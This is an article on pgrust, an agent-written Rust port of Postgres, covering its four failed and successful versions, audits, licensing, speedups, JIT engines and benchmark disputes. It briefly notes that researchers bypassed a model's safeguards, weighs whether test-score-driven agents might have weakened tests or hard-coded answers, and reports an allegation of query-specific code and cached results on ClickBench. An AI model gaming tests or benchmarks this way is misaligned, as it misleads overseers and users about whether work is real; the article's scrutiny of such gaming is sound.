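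One of these types was `Relation`. In Postgres's C code, a `Relation` is a pointer to a `RelationData`, the record that Postgres keeps in memory about a table. Malis considers `&RelationData`, a safe reference to that record, the obvious translation, and Claude's Opus model sometimes used it. At other times Opus made `Relation` a `usize`, which is a whole number big enough to hold a memory address, or an `oid`, the number that identifies a table in Postgres's own records. Suppose that storage needs a function from another crate to close a table:

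```rust
// Slot in the storage crate
static CLOSE_TABLE: OnceLock<fn(Oid)> = OnceLock::new();

// Function in the other crate
pub fn close_table(table: &RelationData) { /* ... */ }
```

The slot is for a function that takes a number, but `close_table` takes a reference to a record, so Rust won't accept it. Around ten thousand seams had a mismatch like this.

These would be hard to fix with small pieces of conversion code. An `oid` identifies the table but contains none of the record's other information, so the program would have to look up the right record each time. A `usize` might hold the record's address, but turning that address back into a reference takes unsafe code, and the compiler can't check that the record is still there. To fix a seam properly, Malis had to remove one of the conflicting definitions, but large parts of the program relied on each. He found this as hard as cleaning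 up the c2rust version.

Malis tried for several days to save pgrust-idiomatic, but fixing all the seams would have used too many tokens. Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Fable, around this time, but it couldn't fix the code either. Malis puts the cost of this version at $50,000.

Most of that money was probably spent in about two weeks. The workflows became available on May 28, and Feng dates the first commits (saved sets of changes) of the next version to June 12. Feng writes that translating Postgres produced a passing result in 13 days. This makes the translation look easier than it was, because Feng leaves out the two attempts between pgrust-og and that next version, and what Malis learned from them.

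### Why the audits missed it

Each audit compared one new crate with its c2rust and C versions. If a crate's code needed only a table's number, an auditor could reasonably accept an `oid` in place of a `Relation`, and another auditor could just as reasonably accept `&RelationData` in a different crate. These choices were wrong only in combination. When an agent audited a crate with a seam, the function for the slot often didn't exist yet. More reviewers wouldn't have helped if each looked at only one crate.

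Normally the compiler would have caught the mistake, because a program won't compile if one crate directly calls a function in another and the types don't match. With a seam, the compiler can't compare the types until someone writes the line that puts the function in the slot, and Malis had left those lines until the end. He had chosen Rust partly because its compiler would catch the agents' mistakes early. Seams delayed that check at thousands of places where crates met, so successful compilation was much less reassuring than it seemed. The regression suite couldn't reveal the problem either, because there was no working database to run it on.

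c2rust avoids this kind of inconsistency because it translates C pointers by the same rule everywhere. Malis doesn't know why Opus translated `Relation` differently in different places. One likely reason is that the subagents worked in separate context windows and didn't have a shared list of earlier decisions. Separate windows may have helped with the regular expression code, where the difficulty was getting through all of it, but they also made it easier for agents to make conflicting choices. Working from Postgres's files didn't prevent this, since a C pointer can become several different types in Rust and nobody had settled which one to use for `Relation`.

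The same problem occurs in much smaller programs. Sim and colleagues tested an earlier translation system, EvoC2Rust, on seven standard Unix command-line tools. None of the translations compiled, because EvoC2Rust had not checked how the parts fit together before assembling the whole program. Their system avoids this by compiling and testing the complete program at every step, which wasn't possible with pgrust-idiomatic.

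A translation system can also keep the types consistent from the start. *SpeC2Rust* (2026) describes a system that records the name and types of each finished function in a registry, so that the model can reuse them in later files. A registry would have helped with functions the agents had already ported, but a seam often needed the types of a function that they hadn't reached yet. *C2RustXW* (2026) describes a system that translates the shared types, global variables and function signatures before the function bodies. If Malis had done this, the agents would have had a single Rust definition of `Relation` before they declared any seams.

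## The version that passed every regression test

Malis started the fourth version, pgrust-fabled, with an empty codebase and much the same method he used for pgrust-idiomatic. Agents again rewrote the c2rust output crate by crate and audited each finished crate. This time they had more information, and they connected the crates as they went.

According to *Postgres in Rust*, Malis gave Claude Fable the code of all three earlier versions and his logs of their technical debt, the shortcuts and flaws that make code hard to change later. An agent could then look up how an earlier version had translated a file and what had gone wrong.

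Malis also changed two of the skills. The one for choosing the next crate now gave priority to filling seams, the function slots that let two crates call each other. The audit skill got a longer list of problems to look for, in particular slots whose types didn't match the functions meant for them. In the case of `close_table`, the compiler finds the mismatch when an agent writes the line that fills the slot:

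```rust
// In the crate that contains close_table
pub fn close_table(table: &RelationData) { /* ... */ }

pub fn fill_slots() {
    // Compiler error: this slot expects a function that takes an Oid
    storage::CLOSE_TABLE.set(close_table).unwrap();
}
```

If an agent writes that line as soon as it has ported `close_table`, it gets the error while little other code depends on the wrong type. It can correct the slot then, so errors don't pile up as they did in pgrust-idiomatic.

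### Mostly the work of Opus

Despite the name, Fable wrote only about 50,000 lines of pgrust-fabled, less than 3 percent of the total. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why. Anthropic released the model on June 9. On June 12, after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, the US government put it under export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable for everyone. Access returned on July 1, after pgrust-fabled was finished.

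There was therefore little time to use Fable. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, according to Anthropic's statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the next day. Feng dates the first commits of pgrust-fabled to June 12 as well.

Malis's account, in which Opus did nearly all the work, is better evidence of who wrote the code than Feng's commit counts, which give Fable a larger role. Of the 7,103 commits from June 12 to June 24, Feng found 832 under the name Claude Fable 5, 6,264 under Malis's and seven under Seibel's. But the busiest day had 1,419 commits, almost one for every minute of the day, so agents must have made most of those under Malis's name.

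Malis ran the audits regularly and kept the seams connected. Now and then he found a problem and had it fixed before going on. At the peak he had 40 subagents running at once, fewer than the hundred or more he had often used for pgrust-idiomatic. When all the code was in Rust, connecting the last seams took a little work and fixing bugs took some more. He puts the cost of this version at $50,000, which brought the total for all four to just over $100,000, the limit he had set himself.

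Opus had also produced the conflicting definitions of `Relation` that made pgrust-idiomatic fail, so a better model can't fully explain the success. The changes in method probably mattered a lot. But the comparison isn't clean, because this time Opus could consult a nearly complete earlier attempt and build on 50,000 lines written by a stronger model. Malis doesn't say how much code the agents reused.

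### What worked on June 25

pgrust-fabled produced the expected output for the whole Postgres 18.3 regression suite, including the planner tests that had stopped pgrust-og. Malis announced the result on June 25 in *pgrust passes 100% of the Postgres regression tests*.

It also passed the isolation tests, which check what happens when transactions overlap. Each test opens several connections and runs their steps in a set order. For example, if one transaction has taken $50 out of an account but hasn't finished, a second connection that reads the account should still see the old balance. If the second connection tries to change the balance, it should have to wait for the first transaction to end. Otherwise, the database can lose one of the two changes.

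pgrust-fabled could also start from a data directory that Postgres 18.3 had created. This directory contains the tables, the indexes, the log of changes and Postgres's own records about them, all in a binary format that a program has to read exactly. A user could try pgrust on a copy of an existing database without exporting and reimporting the data.

Because pgrust-fabled kept Postgres's format, its rows still had 32-bit transaction IDs and the database still needed the vacuum. The July README, *pgrust*, lists multithreading, better JSON support, storage without a vacuum and fewer sudden changes in query plans as future work. These correspond to the four causes of outages that had led Malis to start the project, none of which pgrust-fabled had yet fixed.

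Extensions were a bigger gap. Feng found that the makers had ported 12 of the add-on modules that come with Postgres, but more than 1,600 extensions exist and over 500 are in practical use. To support the rest, pgrust would need either a layer that imitates Postgres's C interfaces, which would bring back unsafe code, or a Rust version of each extension. Rewriting pgvector, which stores the lists of numbers that AI applications use for search, looks manageable at roughly 10,000 lines. PostGIS, which handles maps and locations, has between one and two million lines.

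Malis estimates that pgrust-fabled was about eight times slower than Postgres, though he doesn't say on which workload. He blames the attempt to write the most idiomatic Rust possible. The slowdown came from the way the agents restructured the code, not from Rust itself, since the c2rust version was also in Rust and ran about as fast as Postgres. Malis gives no breakdown, but extra copying is a likely cause. C functions can share a record by passing its address, while in Rust the easiest way to satisfy the ownership rules is often to give each function its own copy.

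### How much Rust, and how safe

Malis describes the result as 1.8 million lines of idiomatic Rust. Feng counted 2.4 million lines, in 3,525 files and 1,464 crates. Neither explains how the lines were counted, so the figures can't be reconciled. One count may include comments, blank lines or machine-translated code that the other leaves out. By either count, pgrust-fabled was about twice as long as the C original and less than half as long as the c2rust version.

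The makers left the parser largely as c2rust had translated it, in unidiomatic Rust with unsafe code. One reader of the repository counted 2,664 blocks and 1,835 functions marked unsafe, and Malis replied that most of them were in the parser. Postgres's parser is generated code, which programmers don't edit by hand, so there was little reason to make it readable. But the parser also handles text straight from users, which makes it a bad place for a memory error. pgrust has roughly the same protection there as Postgres, without the extra safety that was the reason for moving to Rust.

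### Feng's inspection of the tests

Agents wrote nearly all the code with a test score as the goal, so someone, or some agent, could have made the tests easier. Feng checked by having Claude compare 18 of the repository's test files with the official Postgres 18.3 release. The sample included the expected results for joins, numbers, parallel queries and PL/pgSQL, as well as the lists of regression and isolation tests to run. All 18 files matched byte for byte, and none of the roughly 230 entries in the main list was missing. Feng concluded that the result appeared genuine.

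The comparison makes it unlikely that anyone had removed tests or changed the expected answers. It would not detect code that recognizes a test query and returns a stored answer, because such code doesn't change the test files. Feng doesn't mention finding any, and storing answers would be an odd way to pass 46,000 queries for agents that were translating Postgres file by file and being audited against the C code. Feng doesn't report running the full suite, so the score comes from pgrust's makers, but the README gives a command for repeating the test.

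Feng also found that the public test setup was easier than Postgres's in some ways. It ran the test programs one at a time, while Postgres's own test runner starts many of them in groups, with around twenty connections working at once. Running tests concurrently can expose timing errors that never occur when they run in sequence, such as a failure when two users create tables at the same moment.

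The setup also turned off fsync, the call that forces changes onto the disk. This is normal for regression tests, because it saves time and the tests only check the output, but the score therefore doesn't show whether pgrust would keep its data through a power failure. The README's instructions for building and running pgrust turn off fsync too, so a user who followed them could have lost changes the server had already confirmed.

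The default test run did not include the isolation tests. Outsiders needed a separate copy of the Postgres source code to repeat them, which made this half of the announcement harder to check. Feng also found no continuous integration (automatic testing after each change) in the public repository. pgrust-og had used such checks to stop agents from breaking one another's work. Without them, the June result applied only to the code that the makers had tested, and a later change could have broken something unnoticed.

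### What a perfect score leaves open

Postgres itself has had serious bugs while passing this suite. Feng recalls that version 9.3 had a bug in how it recorded rows locked by several transactions at once. The bug corrupted data, and the developers took more than a year of updates to fix it. In 2020, Jepsen, a project that tests databases for consistency errors, found one in Postgres 12.3 under its strictest isolation setting. That setting is supposed to give the same result as running the transactions one after another, but sometimes it did not.

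pgrust-fabled should have inherited the fixes for these bugs, since the agents worked from code that contains them. The greater danger is mistakes that the agents introduced. Postgres's developers wrote the suite to catch their own mistakes in C, and a translator can make different ones. For example, an agent might turn a record that several functions share into separate copies, so that a change to one no longer reaches the others. That can't happen in the C version, so nobody working on Postgres would have had a reason to write a test for it.

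Feng argues more broadly that only part of what makes Postgres reliable is in its code and tests. The rest is in decades of mailing-list discussions about why the developers chose one fix over another, and in the memories of experienced reviewers. A translation doesn't include that knowledge, which matters more for changing pgrust-fabled, the purpose of the project, than for running it as it was. Without it, an agent may remove a strange-looking check that prevents an old failure.

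This is a real difficulty, but much of the history is public and agents can read it. Feng suggests having AI go through the mailing lists and turn old failures into new tests. Malis knows Postgres's internals well, though two people can't review 2 million lines the way Postgres's developers review their own changes.

### Rewrite or translation?

Feng considers pgrust a translation of Postgres rather than a rewrite, and thinks this is why it behaves like Postgres. Feng calls the project "code laundering".

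By then, the makers had changed their own description of *pgrust*. The April README had included the words "from scratch", but by July they had dropped them and called pgrust simply a Postgres rewrite. Malis had also explained on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that the new version began with c2rust. He published his full account around July 19, the date of the podcast episode *pgrust Faster Than Postgres?* (2026), in which Creston Jamison mentions that the post came out that day. The post describes all four attempts and gives the cost of three. "Laundering" suggests hiding where the code came from, but Malis was open about that.

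Feng is right on the main point. Postgres's developers designed the planner, the storage format and the rules for concurrent transactions, and pgrust-fabled reproduces their work. A similar disagreement arose over ScanCode, a Python program that identifies software licenses. An AI agent produced a Rust version, which its publisher presented as independent. AboutCode, the organization behind ScanCode, calls it a mechanical translation and says language models are good at exactly this kind of task.

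In pgrust, though, only the c2rust step was mechanical. The agents then replaced raw pointers with safe types, divided the code into more crates and connected them with seams. These changes lost both Postgres's speed and its compatibility with C extensions, which the c2rust version had kept. Programmers usually call this kind of work a port. It is good evidence that agents can move a very large design into another language, but little evidence about whether they could have come up with the design.

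The port was also harder than it sounds from the 13 days in Feng's summary. After May 7, when pgrust-og had reached 96 percent, the makers took seven weeks and failed twice before they had a translation that passed every regression test. Someone starting today could avoid some of their mistakes by reading Malis's account.

Unlike a new design, a port can reuse the original's bug fixes. When Postgres's developers fix a bug in a C file, an agent can find the corresponding Rust and make the same change. Feng points out that this gets harder as pgrust's makers carry out their planned improvements, because each one moves the code further from the original. But if pgrust never diverges, there is little reason to use it instead of Postgres.

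### The license

Whether pgrust is a translation also matters legally, because a translation of someone else's code is normally a derived work, and the original license still applies. Malis agrees that pgrust is derived from Postgres, but he and Seibel have released it under a different license, the AGPL.

The PostgreSQL License lets anyone use, copy, modify and distribute the software for any purpose, free of charge, as long as the copyright notice and the license text appear in all copies. The AGPL is much stricter, because anyone who distributes a modified version, or lets people use one over a network, must offer those people the source code under the same license. Malis chose it to keep large cloud companies from repackaging pgrust and selling it as their own service, and he offers a separate commercial license to companies that can't accept the AGPL. Some companies forbid AGPL software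 altogether, so pgrust may have fewer users as a result.

Malis holds that he may put a derived work under another license as long as he meets the conditions of the first. That is the usual understanding of permissive licenses, although "relicensing" is an imprecise word for it. He and Seibel can add the AGPL's requirements to their own work and to the combined program, but they can't revoke the permission already granted for the original code, which anyone can still get from Postgres on the old terms.

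They also can't drop the copyright notice. When Feng checked the repository in July, no Rust file had a PostgreSQL copyright notice at the top, and the only attribution Feng could find was in a README among the test data. After the release of v0.2, Malis said the repository included the PostgreSQL License in a NOTICE file. He didn't say when he had added it, so the first release may have gone out without it.

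A single file should be enough, because the license requires the notice in every copy of the software and doesn't mention individual source files. Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Cloudberry (Incubating)*, the notice file of another database derived from Postgres, also credits PostgreSQL and reproduces its copyright lines. If pgrust had left the notice out, it would have had no simple way to get an exemption. *Permissive by choice permanent by accident* explains that PostgreSQL doesn't require contributors to assign their copyright to the project or sign a license agreement, so the rights are spread among many people.

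A more serious license dispute arose over chardet, a Python library that detects text encodings. *You never actually own a project* recounts how Dan Blanchard published a new version in March 2026, crediting Claude as a contributor, and changed the license from the LGPL to the permissive MIT license. The LGPL requires modified versions of a library to stay under the same terms. Mark Pilgrim, the original author, objected that Blanchard had no right to make the change, and the article supports his objection. Malis and Seibel added restrictions rather than removing them, and the license of the original code allows that.

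It is less clear how far the AGPL protects the new Rust code. Copyright generally requires human authorship, and agents wrote nearly all of pgrust-fabled. If a court found too little human creativity in parts of the code, its makers might not be able to enforce the AGPL for those parts.

The main consequence for Postgres is that its developers can't copy pgrust's AGPL code into Postgres and keep releasing the whole under the PostgreSQL License unless the owners of that code give permission. They can still use what pgrust's developers learn. For example, if pgrust's developers find a bug that is also in the C code, Postgres's developers can write their own fix and add a test for it.

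## Making pgrust faster than Postgres

pgrust-fabled was about eight times slower than Postgres. For the fifth version, pgrust-fast, Malis and Seibel changed the design they had just finished copying. They replaced processes with threads, wrote a new query engine and added a second way of storing tables. They released the result as v0.2 in the last week of July 2026.

According to Malis, v0.2 is 10 times as fast as the previous version. On transactional workloads (many small reads and writes), it beats Postgres by 30 percent. On ClickBench, ClickHouse's benchmark for analytical queries, it is 300 times as fast as Postgres and slightly ahead of ClickHouse. The tenfold speedup roughly fits the transactional result, since a database that starts at an eighth of Postgres's speed and becomes 10 times as fast ends up 25 percent ahead. The lead over Postgres on ClickBench is much larger because analytical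 queries read millions of rows, and Postgres does a lot of avoidable work on each row.

### Threads instead of processes

pgrust-fast uses threads where Postgres uses processes, both for connections and for the workers that share a large query. Malis wrote on Hacker News that Rust made this change fairly simple. A Postgres process has its own copy of many global variables, so in pgrust each thread got its own copy. The data that Postgres keeps in a special shared area went into the ordinary memory of the single process, where every thread can reach it.

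Malis illustrates the benefit of threads with a parallel hash join. Suppose a query matches orders with customers. The database can load the customers into a hash table, which finds an entry by its key in about one step, and then look up the customer for each order. With four workers, each loads a quarter of the customers. According to Malis, each Postgres worker builds its own hash table and copies the rows through shared memory to a leader process, which puts them all into a new table, so Postgres does much of the work twice. The workers can't send the leader the memory addresses of their rows instead, because an address is only valid inside one process. Threads share a process, so they can pass addresses without copying the rows.

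Malis's description is out of date for joins. Since version 11, Postgres workers have been able to build one hash table together in shared memory, using offsets instead of addresses. Another commenter told Malis that Postgres has such tables, and said the real difficulty is that shared-memory code takes a lot of work to write. His description fits grouping better. When Postgres counts each customer's orders in parallel, every worker makes partial counts, and the leader combines them.

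pgrust also has a scheduler that slows down queries that use too many resources and gives idle cores to queries that are already running. Malis has put no number on the gain from threads alone, though he attributes much of the progress toward ClickHouse's speed to better parallelism. The commenter disagreed and thought that Postgres's slowness at analytics had very little to do with it.

### Less work for each row

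Postgres's executor handles one row at a time, an approach called the Volcano model. It is simple because each kind of node needs only one function, but a query over 500 million rows calls that function at least 500 million times.

Malis measured the overhead by adding 500 million numbers on an Amazon c8g.4xlarge server with a 16-core ARM processor. Postgres 18.4 took about 20 seconds with the data already in memory and parallel queries turned off. A plain Rust loop took 358 milliseconds. He then wrote a miniature Volcano executor in Rust, with one node to read the numbers and one to add them, and improved it in steps.

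| Program | Total time | Time per number |
|---|---|---|
| Postgres 18.4 | about 20 s | 40 ns |
| Miniature executor, one row at a time | 1.3 s | 2.6 ns |
| With batches of 1,024 | 480 ms | 0.96 ns |
| With the two nodes fused | 358 ms | 0.72 ns |
| With SIMD | 135 ms | 0.27 ns |

With batching, the reading node passes 1,024 numbers at a time, so the adding node makes about 490,000 calls instead of 500 million. The processor can also work through a batch without stopping to determine which function comes next. Most of the remaining time is spent copying numbers into the batch.

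Operator fusion removes the copying by merging the two nodes into one that reads each number and adds it immediately. The code is then the same as the plain loop, so it takes the same time.

SIMD instructions apply one operation to several values at once. Malis's version adds two numbers per instruction and keeps four separate pairs of running totals, so the processor can start one addition before the previous one has finished. Compilers usually avoid doing this on their own for decimal numbers because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. A database that uses SIMD this way may give a slightly different answer from a row-by-row sum, although Postgres's own parallel queries can too.

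The miniature executor ended up 9.6 times as fast as it began. Malis attributes a similar factor, about 10, of the 300-fold speedup to the query engine in v0.2. Because the gains multiply, the other changes have to account for a factor of about 30. Improvements to the executor also don't explain the gap at the top of the table, where even the slow miniature executor is 15 times as fast as Postgres. It has no locks and doesn't have to extract values from Postgres's storage format, and Malis names locking and extraction as two of the biggest sources of overhead. When a reader questioned the 20-second figure, Malis agreed that the comparison with Postgres was not like for like and said he had chosen an amount of data that would fit in memory.

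### Storing tables by column

Postgres stores all the values of a row together. This suits an application that looks up one customer and needs the name, address and balance, but it is wasteful for a query that needs one value from every row. QuestDB, a company that makes an analytical database, describes ClickBench as 43 queries on one table of web traffic with around 100 million rows and 105 columns. If every value took 8 bytes, the whole table would take 84 gigabytes and one column 0.8 gigabytes. A database that stores each column separately can answer a query on one column by reading about 1 percent of the data.

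pgrust's column format, pgrcolumnar, is optional, and a user chooses it for a particular table. Malis doesn't say how much of the factor of 30 comes from it. He has said that a column layout only gets a database part of the way, and that good parallelism and very fast hash tables seem to explain a significant part of ClickHouse's speed.

Column formats are usually slow to write to, because a new row with 105 values has to be written in 105 places. According to the release post for v0.4-beta, Malis and Seibel added full transaction support, fast updates and all of Postgres's index types to pgrcolumnar only in that version. So when v0.2 achieved its 300-fold result, the column format couldn't yet do everything an ordinary Postgres table can.

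In v0.4-beta, users can also keep an ordinary table and build a column index on it. Malis says that without one, pgrust is up to five times faster for queries that read more than a few hundred rows from an ordinary table. Someone who tries pgrust on a copy of an existing Postgres database should expect a speedup closer to five times than 300 until they change how the data is stored.

### When compiling a query pays off

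Malis calls fusing operators by hand a kind of cheating, because the programmer has to know the query in advance. A team can write fused code for a few common combinations of operators, but users will soon send queries that need others. A just-in-time (JIT) compiler solves this by generating the fused code for each query when it arrives.

Postgres has had a JIT compiler for years. It compiles only parts of a query, such as conditions and calculations, and it uses LLVM, a large compiler toolkit that produces fast code but takes a long time to compile it. *Better JIT for Postgres* (vladich, 2026) puts the compile time at tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Scattered Thoughts' *the missing tier for query compilers* reports that the feature brought down the UK's coronavirus dashboard, and that Amazon and Microsoft turn it off by default in their Postgres services. Postgres's developers have since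 also turned it off by default.

Malis's *JIT Compiling Code in 5μs* puts the usual speedup from JIT compilation at two to five times. At a fivefold speedup, a query that takes 10 milliseconds without compilation would run in 2 milliseconds once compiled.

| | Compiling | Running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compilation | – | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Slow compiler | 50 ms | 2 ms | 52 ms |
| pgrust's compiler | 0.005 ms | 2 ms | 2.005 ms |

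The slow compiler takes 50 milliseconds to save 8 milliseconds of running time. Since compiling saves four fifths of a query's running time, it helps only when the query would otherwise take more than 62.5 milliseconds. With a compile time of 5 microseconds, the break-even point is about 6 microseconds, so pgrust can compile every query without first guessing whether compiling will save time. That guess depends on the planner's estimates, which are often wrong.

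Reusing compiled code helps only partly, because queries that differ only in their values can need different plans and therefore different code. Scattered Thoughts gives the example of a search for English-language films from the US, which may call for a scan of the whole table, while the same search for Swahili films from Spain should use an index.

### Copy-and-patch, step by step

pgrust's first JIT compiler used a technique called copy-and-patch. The programmer prepares short pieces of machine code, called stencils, with gaps for the details. At run time, the compiler copies the stencils it needs, one after another, and fills in the gaps. It does almost no analysis, which is why it takes microseconds.

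Malis demonstrates it with a text pattern, `b(an)*`, which matches a "b" followed by any number of repetitions of "an". The stencil that this pattern needs most often has two gaps:

```
read the current character
compare it with [CHARACTER]
if it is different, go to [FAIL]
move to the next character
```

On an ARM processor, each line is one instruction, and each instruction is a number. To fill the first gap, the compiler takes the comparison instruction and inserts the character's code at the right position. The instruction is `7101893f` for "b" and `7101853f` for "a". The compiler uses the stencil three times, for "b", "a" and "n", and adds a few others for the loop and the end. The finished program does this:

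```
        match 'b', otherwise go to FAIL
LOOP:   save the current position
        match 'a', otherwise go to FAIL
        match 'n', otherwise go to FAIL
        go to LOOP
END:    if this is the end of the text, report a match
FAIL:   if there is a saved position, go back to it and continue at END
        otherwise report no match
```

For the text "ban", the program matches the "b", saves its position, matches "an" and returns to the loop. It saves the new position and looks for another "a" but finds the end of the text, so it goes to FAIL. It then restores the position it just saved, continues at END and reports a match.

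An interpreter has to look up what each part of the same pattern means while it reads the text. On a 2,049-character text, Malis's interpreter took 8,301 nanoseconds, the compiled program took 470, and a function he wrote for this one pattern took 393. On 9 characters, the compiled program and the function both took 3.8 nanoseconds, and the interpreter took 45.

Rust's protections don't cover the generated instructions, because the Rust compiler never checks them. Malis's demonstration has room for 4,096 saved positions, and the generated code doesn't check whether that space is full. A "b" followed by 4,096 repetitions of "an" would make it write past the end of its memory, the kind of error Malis moved to Rust to avoid. The demonstration is teaching code, not part of pgrust, but it shows that a JIT compiler needs more testing than ordinary Rust.

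### Gravity

As Scattered Thoughts had pointed out, copy-and-patch doesn't optimize code across stencils, which hurts performance when each stencil does very little. Each stencil has to leave its results where the next one expects them, while a full compiler can analyze a whole loop and keep the most-used values in registers, the processor's fastest storage. Malis concluded that queries could run much faster than copy-and-patch allowed, and in v0.4-beta he and Seibel replaced it with a new engine called Gravity.

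They began by finding out how fast analytical queries could run. Claude wrote a separate Rust program for each query in a collection. Each program read pgrust's column files directly and did only what its query needed. The programs were roughly four times as fast as existing analytical databases such as ClickHouse, a speed Malis calls "light speed". Malis and Seibel then studied the programs for tricks that Gravity could apply automatically. They aimed to get within 20 percent of light speed on any query.

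Gravity leaves the parser and the planner as they were and takes over once there is a plan. This is a shortened version of Malis's example, which finds the ten users with the most visits to pages with "google" in the address:

```sql
SELECT UserID, COUNT(*), MIN(URL)
FROM hits
WHERE URL LIKE '%google%'
GROUP BY UserID
ORDER BY COUNT(*) DESC LIMIT 10;
```

Gravity first divides the plan into pipelines, series of steps that a row can go through without waiting for other rows. The first pipeline reads the table, drops the rows without "google" and counts the rest by user in a hash table. It has to end there because no user's count is final until the last row has been read. The second pipeline reads the finished counts and keeps the ten highest, and the third returns them.

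Gravity then turns each pipeline into a single function. For the first pipeline, the function amounts to this loop:

```
for each row:
    if the URL's code has no "google" mark, skip the row
    if this is a different user from the previous row:
        put the previous user's results in the hash table
        start on the new user
    add 1 to the count
    keep the lower of the two URL codes
```

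The loop does the work of a scan, a filter and an aggregation, so Gravity fuses these operators for a query that nobody prepared for. Because pgrcolumnar stores each different URL once in a dictionary and only its 4-byte code in the rows, the engine can search each URL for "google" once and record the answer in a single bit. If a million rows have the same URL, it checks that bit a million times but searches the text only once. It also finds the alphabetically first URL by comparing codes, which works if the codes are in alphabetical order.

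When consecutive rows belong to the same user, the loop also saves time by keeping the count in a register instead of accessing the hash table.

Gravity first generates this function in a Lisp-like intermediate language, then translates it into machine code. The earlier compiler's stencils were ARM instructions, so it worked only on ARM processors such as the one in Malis's test server. Most servers have x86 processors from Intel or AMD, so they couldn't use the JIT before v0.4-beta. The intermediate language let Malis and Seibel add support for x86 and WebAssembly, the format for programs that run in a browser, by writing a new final translation step for each.

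In Malis's test, Gravity added up 500 million rows on one core in 286 milliseconds, almost matching the 285 for a handwritten Rust loop. But a plain loop isn't the fastest way to add numbers, and Malis's SIMD version took only 135 milliseconds in August. The announcement lists Postgres as about 280 times slower, or 80 seconds, but in August Postgres added 500 million numbers in 20 seconds. Malis probably used a different setup, which clearly has a large effect on the speedup over Postgres.

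### The benchmark numbers

| Version | Transactions | ClickBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, July 2026 | 50% faster than Postgres | 300 times Postgres, half the speed of ClickHouse |
| v0.2, July 2026 | 30% faster than Postgres | 300 times Postgres, 18.5% ahead of ClickHouse |
| v0.4-beta, October 2026 | no new figure | up to 3 times ClickHouse |

The figures Malis gave on Hacker News for the unreleased version don't quite fit those for v0.2. Going from half of ClickHouse's speed to 18.5 percent faster than ClickHouse means becoming about 2.4 times as fast, yet the reported speedup over Postgres stayed at 300 times. He may have rounded that number or measured it differently, so it is best read as "hundreds of times".

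Some Hacker News readers doubted the 50 percent figure. One asked whether it held for everything, and Malis replied that it came specifically from Percona's version of TPC-C, a benchmark that simulates a company processing orders. He attributed the speedup to batching, loading data before the processor needs it, and several smaller changes. He hasn't explained why the figure was 30 percent at release.

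Another reader asked whether fsync was on, which was a fair question because the README's instructions for running pgrust turned it off. If a transaction takes 1 millisecond of computing and 1 millisecond of waiting for the disk, turning off fsync doubles the speed, a much bigger gain than 30 percent. If Malis turned it off for both databases, the comparison is fair but doesn't apply to anyone who needs their data to survive a power failure. If he turned it off only for pgrust, the comparison is worthless. He reports the 30 percent gain in his v0.2 post but doesn't give the fsync setting, so the transactional result needs an independent test before anyone relies on it. ClickBench is much less affected because its queries only read data.

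The effect of an optimization also depends on the hardware. Malis mentions one that made pgrust 20 percent faster on his Mac but no faster on the c8g.4xlarge, because the server's instruction cache, the small memory from which a processor reads its next instructions, was already full.

The claim that pgrust is three times as fast as ClickHouse is in more serious doubt. Milovidov proposed removing pgrust from ClickBench, alleging that a preview of v0.4 contained query-specific code and cached results. ClickBench runs each query three times and requires databases to turn off such caches, since a stored answer makes the second and third runs almost instant. If he is right about the cache, the times for those two runs don't measure query speed.

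The other allegation is harder to judge from the outside. Malis and Seibel openly took ideas from programs written for single queries. The benchmark has helped them build a better engine if Gravity applies those ideas wherever they are valid. But if Gravity applies them only when it recognizes a ClickBench query, other queries will be slower than the score suggests. The simplest check would be to change the queries a little, or write new ones for the same table, and see whether Gravity is still faster than ClickHouse.

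Milovidov works for the competitor that Malis claims pgrust beats, but Malis has just as much at stake. Malis repeated the claim on October 29 and linked to ClickBench's results. "Up to three times" is the best case, not an average, and a benchmark with one table doesn't test how pgrust handles joins between large tables.

A benchmark may also overstate v0.4-beta's speed because of how it uses memory. It lets sorts and hash tables grow as long as the machine has memory to spare, and moves a query's intermediate results to disk only when memory runs low. It also enlarges or shrinks its cache of table data as needed. Malis warns that, apart from the few queries it may refuse, some will run slower if they are very large or the machine is small. A benchmark that runs one query at a time on a large server will rarely hit those limits, but a busy company database might.

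### Is Rust the reason?

pgrust's own history suggests that the speed comes from the design, since the c2rust version, pgrust-fabled and pgrust-fast are all in Rust but run at very different speeds. ClickHouse, which v0.2 only narrowly beat, is written in C++.

The techniques are well known, too. In *Incremental Fusion*, Wagner, Kohn and colleagues write that fast analytical engines either process rows in batches or compile code for each query. C programmers can do the same in Postgres. The pg_jitter project, by vladich, gives the existing C version a faster JIT compiler, and other extensions run DuckDB, an analytical database written in C++, inside or alongside Postgres. One Hacker News commenter found that two of the DuckDB extensions performed as well as ClickHouse.

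Postgres's developers know about the problem. *batching in executor* (2026), a set of slides from the FOSDEM conference, lists improvements to the executor since version 10, including JIT compilation and faster row decoding. These reduced the work per row, but Postgres still incurs overhead for every row, so the slides propose processing rows in batches. Changing the Postgres executor is slow because many people have to agree and existing extensions must keep working, constraints that Malis and Seibel didn't have.

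Rust may still have helped indirectly, because its compiler catches many of the errors that moving from processes to threads can introduce. That would have made the redesign quicker or safer, but a speed test can't measure that benefit.

### What a compiler costs now

Malis, who titled an earlier version of his post *How AI Changes the Economics of JIT Compilers*, argues that many programs would benefit from a JIT compiler but few have one, because writing one used to take rare skills. The programmer had to know which instructions a processor needs and how to encode them as numbers. Malis had never written assembly, the readable form of machine code. He described the compiler's overall design to a coding agent, which worked out the instructions, and he found the job much easier than he had expected. He thinks writing the code used to be the hard part of making a JIT compiler, contrary to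 some programmers' claim that AI doesn't help much because writing code was never the hard part.

He overstates how rare such compilers were, writing that no production-ready database has its own JIT compiler and that all of them use LLVM or generate C or C++. Scattered Thoughts points out that Umbra, a research database with a commercial successor called CedarDB, has its own fast compiler. SingleStore also has a quick compilation mode built on a small library, and web browsers have had compilers of this kind for years. Umbra's query compiler has about 30,000 lines, of which about 4,000 generate machine code. From counts like these, Scattered Thoughts tentatively concludes that a fast, simple compiler is probably not vastly harder to write than a good batching engine.

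Even so, 30,000 lines of specialist code is a lot for a small team to maintain. If a database can run a query both with and without compilation, both methods have to give the same answer, and every new type of processor needs its own instructions. AI reduces this work too, but it also lets people build things they can't easily check. Someone who has never written assembly will have trouble spotting a wrong instruction and has to rely on tests to find it.

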